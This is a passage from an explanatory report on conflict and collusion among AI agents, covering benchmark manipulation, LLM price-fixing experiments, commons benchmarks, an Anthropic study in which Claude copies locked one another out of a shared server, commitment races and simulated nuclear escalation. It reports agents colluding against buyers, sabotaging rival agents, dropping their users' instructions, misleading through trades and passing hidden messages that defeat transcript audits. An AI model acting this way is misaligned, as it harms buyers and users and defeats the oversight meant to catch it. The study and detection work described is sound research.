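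In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers. Many resembled aid or credit. Of the 86, 34 went to agents that could not otherwise have paid the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. In a separate world without puzzles to solve, agents sent 76 public messages but made no transfers. Zhang and Shang infer that productive work helps trade emerge, but they base this on only one world without work, and two of the 12 main worlds also had no transfers. The models' training data also included a great deal about loans and elections, so "emergence" here means that agents applied familiar ideas unprompted.

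The better-supported finding is that control over work increased inequality. In half of the main worlds, the agents elected one agent to assign the puzzles. In the other half, they held the same election, but the system assigned the puzzles at random. Giving the elected agent real control raised the study's inequality index by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also reduced the number of days on which puzzles went unassigned. In four other worlds, energy had no effect on survival. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched comparison worlds to 1, but the agents competed for control of the work by promising access to puzzles 36 times and trading votes for access five times.

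### Agents that mislead a market

Trading programs learned to manipulate markets before language models could shop. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman studied one case in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023). A benchmark is a reference price, calculated from actual trades, that determines what other contracts pay. In a simulated market, the researchers trained an agent by trial and error to make as much money as it could while holding a contract whose value depended on the benchmark. The agent learned to make trades that lost money but shifted the benchmark in its favour. For example, if a contract pays $1,000 for every dollar the benchmark rises, its holder can lose $300 on overpriced purchases, raise the benchmark by 50 cents and collect an extra $500 from the other party to the contract, for a net gain of $200.

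The agent in that study practiced deception without being told to. A profit target and a price it could influence were enough, and in many markets an agent that faithfully serves its principal has both. That agent could mislead only through its trades, but agents that negotiate in ordinary language can also mislead through what they write. In Magentic Marketplace, some of the models followed instructions that sellers had hidden in their messages. AP2's signatures would not necessarily stop a sale made this way, because the mandates would still be valid if the purchase stayed within the user's limits.

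## How AI sellers come to fix prices

If sellers' AI agents stop undercutting one another, every buyer pays more, even though no agent has lied or broken into anything. Agents can collude in this way without being told to, and in many experiments they did so without exchanging any messages.

### Why one round drives the price to cost

Economists usually start from the Bertrand model, in which sellers of an identical product set their prices at the same time and every buyer goes to the cheapest. Suppose three online shops sell the same memory card. Each shop pays $10 per card, and 90 buyers a day are willing to pay up to $20. If all three charge $20, they split the buyers and each make a daily profit of $300. But a shop that charges $19.99 gets all 90 buyers and makes $899.10. The other two then have a reason to charge $19.98, and so on down. With two or more sellers, the only stable price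 in a single round is the $10 cost, or a cent above it because prices come in whole cents.

Real products usually differ a little, so a price cut wins only some of a rival's customers. The one-round equilibrium price is then somewhat above cost, and researchers treat it as the competitive level. Most experiments with pricing agents assume products that differ in this way.

### When a high price can last

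Sellers that meet every day can punish undercutting, just as the two companies sharing a computing service could punish flooding. Suppose each shop charges $20 until somebody undercuts that price, and then charges $10 forever. A dollar tomorrow is again worth *d* dollars today. Sticking to $20 is worth $300/(1 − *d*) to each shop. Undercutting earns a shop almost $900 in profit today and nothing afterwards. The high price therefore holds if 300/(1 − *d*) is at least 900, which requires *d* to be at least two thirds.

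The general condition follows in the same way. If *n* sellers share a total profit of *M* per round, each compares its share forever with the whole amount once:

(*M*/*n*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *M*, so *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. With more sellers, each gets a smaller share from cooperating, but the reward for undercutting stays the same. *M* cancels out, so in this model a price of $12 is no easier to sustain than $20.

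Software can meet this condition easily. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a dollar one hour from now is worth 0.999994 dollars now, so agents that reprice every hour are patient enough to collude even in a market with thousands of sellers. But they must also notice price cuts quickly. If rivals take *k* rounds to respond, the undercutter profits for *k* rounds, and the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With three sellers and *d* = 0.9, the threshold is 0.67, so the high price survives a delay of three rounds (0.73) but not four (0.66). Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, see this as a danger of pricing software because the faster it detects and answers a price cut, the less anyone gains by making one.

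Collusion is possible when this condition holds, but it may not happen. Charging $10 forever is also an equilibrium, and patient sellers could sustain any price in between, so they have to settle on the same one. In explicit collusion they do this by communicating, for example by agreeing on a minimum price. In tacit collusion each seller watches the others' prices without communicating, and avoids undercutting them because it expects them to retaliate. Buyers pay the same in both cases, but the law treats the two very differently.

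### Programs that learned to punish

Simple learning programs can discover tacit collusion by trial and error, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. With 15 possible prices and two sellers that remember only the previous round, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. After each round, the program updates one entry:

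new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (profit this round + *d* × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate *a* determines how much the latest round counts. Suppose *a* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.95. If the old estimate is 100, the profit is 8 and the best estimate in the next situation is also 100, the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.95 × 100) = 100.3. Punishment is effective because the update includes the best estimate in the next situation. If a price cut leads to a situation in which the rival also charges little, the estimates there are low, and they lower the estimate for the price cut.

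The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less as time went on. They had no information about the market and could communicate only through their prices. Even so, their profits rose 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

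High prices alone would not prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed the conditions that collusion needs, and found that the programs priced high only when punishment could work. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish a rival, made little extra profit. When the researchers lowered *d*, the weight given to future profits, from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from more than 80% to 16%, and much of that 16% could come from the limited choice of prices.

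They were also slow. At a typical setting, a pair took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would tolerate random experiments for that long.

### What happened at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed suddenly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

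Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand. In the first version of the study, released by Assad and colleagues in 2020, adoption raised margins (the gap between price and cost) by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, later gave higher estimates of about 15% on average and almost 40% in markets of two or three stations that all adopted.

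The increase in margins was much weaker at stations with no competitors. Those stations should also benefit if software raises margins innocently, by predicting demand better or by charging more when drivers are less sensitive to price. In markets where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut but no more likely to follow a price increase, which also fits with tacit collusion. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any firm. The data don't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. If they did, the supplier might have helped to coordinate prices.

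### Language models need no training period

A language model can set prices as soon as it is deployed. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two GPT-4 agents in a market much like Calvano and colleagues', in runs of 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales, and wrote notes to themselves for the next round. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no hint that they should cooperate or retaliate. Prices rose above the competitive level quickly and consistently.

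The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In one version, the researchers warned the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In another, they pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to high prices, but under the first, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. A lack of information doesn't explain this, since the agents given the first version said yes in all 20 trials when asked whether undercutting increases sales.

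The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars, since most sentences in their notes that mentioned price wars were about avoiding them. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars and let it choose again. The warning raised prices by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price, and plans to undercut lowered them by about the same amount. This is good evidence that the notes influence pricing, but the threat of retaliation can explain only part of the high prices. After a rival cut its price by a dollar, agents with the first version of the instructions cut theirs by about 10 cents on average in the next round, and agents with the second by about 2 cents. These cuts are far milder than in the textbook model, where prices collapse to cost.

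The newer GPT-5.2 still priced above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Profits rose about 43% of the way to the monopoly level. This gain was smaller than the Q-learning programs', but GPT-5.2 needed only 300 rounds.

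Buyers' agents can also collude by keeping their bids low. In an auction with two GPT-4 bidders, agents reminded that low bids mean higher profits kept 11.5% of the item's value as profit on average, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that high bids win more often.

### With and without a private channel

In those experiments the agents could communicate only through prices or bids. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on agents that could also talk to each other. It placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, gave them the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches.

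Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still "price-matched to the penny" by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker than for the private channel. The price floor agreed there is hard to explain except as collusion, while matched prices could also result from competition. Identical sellers in perfect competition would all charge their cost, and Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were.

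Other experiments also suggest that agents will use a private channel if they have one. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat to form cartels in a simulated auction. One seller, for example, proposed that everyone ask for 63 in the next round. Agents have formed cartels in a simulated vending-machine business as well. Talking helps several sellers settle on one price out of many, a problem that patience alone doesn't solve.

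### How fragile is it?

In these experiments, two copies of one model, with the same instructions and data, compete in a market that never changes. Critics point out that real markets do change, and that real competitors use different systems and have different goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested several such differences with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made some agents patient and others short-sighted by changing the period over which their instructions told them to maximise profit.

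| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One large and one small model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
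| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between agents weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. The effect of adding sellers is less simple than the formula suggests. Three agents reached higher prices than two but took longer to reach them, and five did not sustain collusion within the experiment. These five agents could coordinate only through prices, while Anthropic's groups of up to eight could talk. Having more sellers may therefore offer much less protection against collusion once agents can communicate.

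The petrol results are consistent with this picture, since margins rose only where every station adopted the software. But variety doesn't always protect buyers. When Fish and colleagues gave the two agents different versions of the instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price. However, the agent told about undercutting earned more than its rival, which gives sellers a reason to choose the more aggressive instructions. That incentive works against collusion if owners notice it and test their prompts.

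Critics can also argue that the outcome depends on the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market with identical products, where the cheapest seller took every buyer. Most standard learning programs settled on prices near cost. After 10 million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm had reached the competitive region. When UCB played against itself, it kept prices at 93% of the way from cost to the maximum. High prices are therefore not a general property of learning programs, and the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the market.

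For language models, whether prices stayed high depended on how the researchers connected the models to the market. Agents that saw the full list of past prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high, but agents that received a summary and updated their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved their prices toward cost when they faced copies of themselves. When the researchers mixed different set-ups, some agents developed a cycle. One agent posted a very high price, and its rival stayed just below it. The first agent then briefly dropped its price to win customers before raising it again. Prices never settled, but both sellers could keep them above cost.

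Sellers may also switch to language models for ordinary business reasons. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language model agents earned more than standard learning programs because they adapted faster. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that used rivals' prices to calculate what every alternative price would have earned.

The critics have shown that collusion is far from automatic. But markets with two or three sellers, public prices and popular off-the-shelf models are not unusual, and they have most of the features that made collusion work in the laboratory. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how relying on the same pre-trained model can itself make it easier for two sellers to collude.

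### How to detect collusion

Price records alone are a poor basis for detecting collusion, because similar prices can reflect similar costs. One alternative is to read the agents' reasoning, which operators of language models can often record. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this with nine models in markets of two and three sellers. The most collusive model's stated intent to cooperate was accurate, but its explanation of how it set prices was unreliable. The model with the most reliable explanations of its reasoning also kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that reading the reasoning can't be the only safeguard.

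Agents' messages can also suggest more harm than their actions cause. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that share a task, such as arranging patient transfers between hospitals, and opened a secret channel between two of them. Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude there without being told to. The researchers compared what the agents wrote with the harm their actions did, measured as the drop in the team's score from a normal run. Agents often planned to collude but then chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". In such cases, an auditor who read only the messages would overestimate the harm, while one who looked only at the actions would miss the attempt. The same concern applies outside markets, for instance to agents that coordinated without permission in security tests. Models can also sometimes pass hidden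 messages, so a transcript that shows no coordination does not rule it out.

In a real market, it is hard to find an equivalent of the normal run, because nobody observes what the competitive price would have been. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing systems in simulated markets before firms use them. A tester could cut a rival's price and see whether the system retaliates to restore the high price. For language models, the test would have to cover the whole deployment, including what data the agent receives, how often it sets prices and which competitors it faces, because Bichler and colleagues found that prompts and models alone do not determine prices.

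### Remedies and their side effects

Limiting the data available to pricing agents is the remedy with the clearest experimental support. In Keppo and colleagues' study, prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one agent had less access to its rival's past prices. But buyers use price data too, so restricting it could hurt them. Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, and pricing software can use the same data to monitor every competitor.

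Changes to how agents learn can also reduce collusion. Q-learning programs collude less when they give less weight to future profits or have no memory, and Bichler and colleagues found that giving language models summarised, less frequent updates made them compete more in some markets. Instructions are less dependable. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make retaliation less of a deterrent, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. No seller gains from making its own agent less profitable, so a platform or regulator would probably have to impose such changes.

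A platform could also require coarser price steps, such as whole dollars, to make it harder for agents to signal with tiny price changes. In the Bertrand model, however, this could make collusion easier to sustain, because it weakens the incentive to undercut that keeps prices low. If the three memory-card shops had to price in steps of $2, an undercutter would have to drop from $20 to $18 and would earn $720 instead of almost $900. Collusion would then hold once *d* reached 0.58, rather than 0.67. Coarse steps might still disrupt a particular learning program.

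### What the law prohibits

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements between competitors, not to high prices as such. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, explains in *Old Crime, New Code* (2026) how this applies to pricing software. Most cases so far concern a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which competitors (the spokes) all use one software supplier (the hub). Whether the competitors also have an agreement among themselves (the "rim") is decisive, because such an agreement makes criminal charges possible and lets courts apply the per se rule, which condemns price-fixing without a detailed analysis of its effects.

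Courts have reached different results on this point. In December 2024, a Seattle court allowed a price-fixing claim against the software company Yardi to proceed under the per se rule. Other courts dismissed the claims in two cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. In a March 2025 court filing described in Mondaq's *Collusion by code*, the Justice Department argued that the per se rule can cover competitors' joint use of a pricing algorithm even if they don't always use it in the same way.

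The department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, mainly restricts how the company uses and shares data. RealPage may continue to sell pricing software, but it may use only rental data that is at least 12 months old, may not report rental prices for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. By mid-2026, the department had not brought a criminal case over an algorithmic pricing tool, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases*.

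Glad argues that a language model could also act as a hub if competitors feed it confidential data and know that it will shape one another's prices. He places the intent in the human decision to contribute to such a system and rely on it. This would cover a manager who knowingly sends an agent to arrange a cartel. It's less clear how his argument would apply to Anthropic's experiment, in which agents with an ordinary profit goal agreed on price floors by themselves. Glad said he was not setting out a legal theory for charging such cases. The law is even less able to reach tacit collusion, because two shops whose agents watch and match each other's public prices have made no agreement.

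European Union law leaves a similar gap. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, but a firm may still adapt independently to the prices it observes. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming its algorithm. This rule assigns responsibility for collusion that is already illegal but does not make tacit collusion illegal. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm that adopted pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, even if tacit collusion followed. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, an advisory body, suggested that if the evidence of harm grew, firms accused of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithms did not contribute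 to it, and the software's suppliers might also become liable.

Some economists would go further and prohibit pricing rules that sustain collusion, whether or not the firms communicate. This is workable for a program whose code contains an explicit pricing rule, but a language model has no such rule to inspect. Even a careful merchant can't rely on asking the model whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

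## Conflict between agents with different goals

Sellers that stop undercutting one another are cooperating at their customers' expense. In most other settings, people want agents to cooperate, and the danger is that they won't. When agents with different goals fail to cooperate, the failure counts as conflict, whether it leads to an empty lake, a sabotaged server or a war.

### A shared fish stock

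A commons is a resource that many can use and nobody controls alone. Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave at the end of a month doubles by the start of the next, up to that limit. If each fisher catches 10 tons a month from a full lake, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the five can continue indefinitely.

Suppose one fisher catches 20 tons while the others keep to 10. Only 40 tons remain, and they grow to 80. To bring the lake back to 100, the fishers must leave 50 tons the next month, so they can catch only 30 in total, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy fisher gets 26 tons instead of 20, while each of the others gets 16. Every extra ton reduces the group's catch a month later by two tons, but the fisher that takes it bears only a fifth of that loss.

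If all five catch 20 tons, the lake is empty after one month. Each ends the year with 20 tons, but could have had 120 by catching less each month. Even selfish fishers therefore have good reason to agree on a limit. They have to work out how much they can catch without depleting the lake, divide that amount among themselves, and keep to the agreement even when cheating a little would benefit them.

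### How language models manage a commons

These numbers come from GovSim, a benchmark introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) to test whether language models can share a resource. In the fishing scenario, five copies of a model privately choose how much to catch, then see what the others took and discuss it. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run succeeds if it lasts 12 months. The other two scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

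GPT-4o did best of the 15 models in the study, lasting the full year in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Most models never succeeded in any scenario. Four of them averaged exactly 20 tons per agent, the amount each agent gets if the group empties the lake in the first month.

Greed explained some of the failures, but Piatti and colleagues attribute most of them to models that could not foresee how their catches would affect the group. Survival improved when a prompt pointed out that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The researchers call this universalisation, after the moral question "What if everybody did that?" But the prompt also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so the improvement may have come as much from easier arithmetic as from moral reasoning. Letting the agents talk to each other also reduced overuse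 by 21%. Cooperation remained fragile, though. When a newcomer with purely selfish instructions joined four GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell to 33.3% and the average catch fell from 66 tons to 35.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that large models, but not small ones, could sustain the fishery without the universalisation prompt. The researchers also mixed a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found that strong agents could lead weak ones to fish more sustainably.

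Later studies changed the rules, so their results are not directly comparable with the 53.3%. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents a pool of money that doubled each round and paid them both for what they took and for what they left. When the agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main results survived every run. One of them was GPT-4o-mini, which does badly in the original fishery, so the new payoffs probably made restraint easier. Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" chose after seeing what the others had taken, and a "king" could also take everything that was left.

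| Model | Runs survived among equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only five runs, but the overall drop is too large to be due to chance. Good results among equals are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when one agent acts faster or has more access than the rest.

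*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses a variant closer to the original fishery. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish per round and dropped out permanently if it could not cover them. A full lake could supply 50 units a round, well above the 35 they needed. Even so, in groups built on eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, all five agents survived all 12 rounds in only 52.5% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

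The way these groups failed had changed since 2024. A single agent almost never took more than the group's sustainable catch, but in about 21% of rounds the agents' smaller catches together exceeded it. Rehm also let some groups write binding laws as computer code and vote on them. Their success rate rose to 75%, and five of the eight models succeeded in every run. The overall improvement is only suggestive because it loses statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons.

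Laws helped much less when the lake could not feed everyone. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, and only 2.5% of groups with laws avoided starvation, while no group without laws did. Agents often proposed expelling members so that the rest could survive, then voted the proposals down. A starting reserve of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, and all five agents stayed in the group in 10 of the 11 successful runs. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know how well those would do.

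### One server, three instructions

Unlike the fishers, who know from the start that they share a lake, the agents in a study by Anthropic did not know they were sharing anything. Each episode used three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine ran a backend, the part of an application that users don't see, written in Python. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite this backend in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and did not mention the other two copies. The copies had four hours to work in each episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

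An agent that installed its own version would soon find it replaced or disrupted. The other agents were just following their instructions, but all the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and attacked the others', which looked to the others like proof of hostility. This spiral led agents to lock one another out of the server, shut down one another's programs and disguise their own. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the same spiral between states that mistake each other's defences for preparations to attack.

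Anthropic classified an episode as ending by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a solution. Some episodes never settled. Truces were the usual outcome with Mythos 5, at 98% of episodes, but not with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Agents that reached a truce had usually realised that the others had conflicting orders. Many apologised in messages or shared files, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. This was a sensible outcome, because no agent could know which language the owner of the backend wanted.

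The 98% figure does not count the damage that agents did before making peace, including lockouts that the Mythos models later reversed. Anthropic concludes that a model's skill at tasks is separate from how peacefully it behaves, since a more capable model can also take forceful action sooner. It says the older models fought endlessly because they did not consider what the other agents were trying to do. All the agents were Claude models facing copies of themselves, so it is unclear whether they would make peace as readily with another company's agent.

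In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled their conflict with a contest over which language made the application run best. The Rust agent proposed it partly because Rust was likely to win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The contest ended the conflict because all three agents treated the result as binding, but the losers stopped following their users' instructions when they handed over the backend.

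### Why commitment cuts both ways

Agreements often fail because one side can break them. Two companies' agents that share a computing service may promise to limit their requests, but either can start flooding the service a minute later. If both agents could bind themselves to this promise, each company would get $300 a day instead of $200.

Commitment makes threats credible in the same way. Suppose an agent can disrupt a company's website, which would cost the company $100 and the agent $10. The agent demands $60 not to do it. Without commitment, the company can refuse, because attacking after a refusal would only cost the agent money. If the agent has visibly programmed itself to attack after any refusal, the company is better off paying. The company could protect itself by committing first never to pay, which would make the threat pointless. But if both have committed, the attack goes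 ahead and both lose money.

Hammond and colleagues warn that AI could make such coercion easier and more widespread. An agent might threaten to reveal private information found through surveillance, or to cripple another agent by hacking it. The danger increases if AI improves attacks faster than defences. They also note that commitments can protect against threats, as when a government refuses to negotiate with terrorists, so banning all commitments would also remove a defence.

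Because the first to commit often gains, agents may hurry to do so. The writer Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in 2019 as a commitment race. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they cannot agree. If neither has committed, they settle on $50 each. An agent can instead bind itself in advance to demand $80. A rival that has not bound itself will then accept $20, which is better than nothing, but if both have bound themselves, both get nothing. If the probability that the rival has bound itself is *q*, the average results are

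- binding oneself: 80(1 − *q*)
- staying flexible: 20*q* + 50(1 − *q*)

Binding itself is better for an agent whenever *q*, the probability that its rival does the same, is below 0.6. In the equilibrium where both agents use the same strategy, each binds itself 60% of the time and gets $32 on average. In 36% of cases both bind themselves and get nothing. If neither could bind itself, each would get $50. An agent that waits to learn about its rival may find that the rival has already bound itself, so each is tempted to act early, when it knows least about the other.

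The best-known automatic threat is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the mid-1980s that Western writers call Dead Hand. If it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the leadership, it could pass on the authority to launch a retaliatory strike. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, later argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured could wait when a warning was uncertain. However, the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an attack.

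Automatic retaliation can also turn an error into a catastrophe. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. A machine committed to retaliating on that signal would have launched. Hammond and colleagues list human oversight and limits on commitment among the possible safeguards. Both have a drawback, because an agent's promises, like its threats, are less credible if its principal can always overrule it.

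### Escalation in simulated wars

Researchers have tested how language models handle threats by having them play national leaders. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had eight "nation agents" respond to one another over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war, and that each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and even to nuclear weapons. They also built up arms in games that began without a crisis. The literature review in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that such studies often found escalation, but that models differed widely.

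Newer models escalated too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. At most, the models reduced the level of violence.

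Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because random accidents in the simulation made an already extreme choice worse.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. It won 75% of its matches with a deadline and none without. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear strike after its rival had come to expect bluffs. A model's past restraint is therefore a poor guide to what it will do when it is about to lose.

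In Payne's games, threats also provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides had high credibility. One possible reason is that a leader who believes a threat may decide to strike first. These results complicate the argument by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied deterrence, that a threat works if a state can show resolve and limit its own freedom to back down.

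These games are weak evidence of what the same models would do in a real crisis. There were only 21 games, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat concessions as defeat. Advising a government is also a different task from playing these games. Hammond and colleagues point out that a reliable AI adviser might help prevent escalation, because it could weigh more information than people can and better estimate its own uncertainty. But Payne's results give no reason to assume that models will seek compromise by default.

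### Rewards, sanctions and contracts

The most direct remedy is for agents to make cooperation more profitable. The two companies that share a computing service could agree that whoever floods it while the other holds back must pay the other $150. If one company held back, the other would then earn less by flooding than by holding back too, as it did under the service's $150 charge. If one company flooded, the other would earn $250 by holding back, instead of $100, which is more than the $200 it would earn by flooding too. Both agents would therefore hold back, and neither would owe the payment.

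Hammond and colleagues (2025) wrote that methods for agents to learn to reward or influence one another had worked only with simple learning programs in simple games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways to support cooperation among language models. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games like the prisoner's dilemma. Without any of the four supports, all the recent models defected almost every time.

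The researchers then let the agents play repeatedly with the same partner, see a new partner's record, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract with payments. A mediator for the computing service might hold back for both companies if both delegate to it but flood the service for a company that delegates alone, so an agent risks nothing by delegating. In the mediator and contract versions, the agents proposed the terms and voted on them.

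| Support for cooperation | Share of the possible gain that agents achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Partner's record | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

In theory, perfectly rational agents could cooperate fully under each of these arrangements, so the gap between 23% and 80% shows how much depends on whether actual models can use them. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who switched to the most successful models, cooperation under repeated play, mediators and contracts rose to nearly 100%. However, the experiment enforced every contract automatically, while outside the laboratory someone has to establish who broke the agreement and collect the money.

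### Code that other agents can read

Software agents might not need an enforcer if they could inspect each other. Each company could submit a program that reads its rival's code before acting. A simple example is: "Hold back if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise flood." If both companies submit this program, each gets $300. A company that switches to any other program gets at most $200, because its rival then floods. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round.

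This program is brittle, because an equally cooperative rival with one extra space in its code would trigger flooding. Theorists have designed more flexible programs that look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. But Hammond and colleagues describe most of these results as theoretical. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers and on its instructions, and nobody can yet prove from these what it will do. Companies may also refuse to reveal their agents' instructions because a rival could use them to exploit the agents.

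### Making conflict less destructive

A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents act so that no principal is worse off than before, however the original conflict would have turned out. Suppose two agents sometimes fight over an asset worth $100. Each has a 50% chance of winning, but a fight destroys $40 of the asset's value, so each gets $30 on average. Their principals could tell them to toss a coin whenever they would have fought. The winner would get the whole asset, so each would get $50 on average.

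The coin toss leaves an agent with less to lose, so it may demand more and "fight" more often. The principals must therefore tell their agents to bargain as if a fight still cost $40, even though it no longer does. If the agents do so reliably, the principals gain whenever there would have been a fight and lose nothing otherwise. The principals don't have to predict who would have won or agree on a fair division.

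The contest among the Mythos 5 agents also replaced a destructive fight with a harmless one, but it was not a safe Pareto improvement because it gave the Rust agent an advantage the others might not otherwise have conceded. For safe Pareto improvements, Hammond and colleagues cite a mathematical result from 2022 but no experiments with language models. The idea also depends on trust, since each principal needs to know that the other's agent has these instructions and will follow them.

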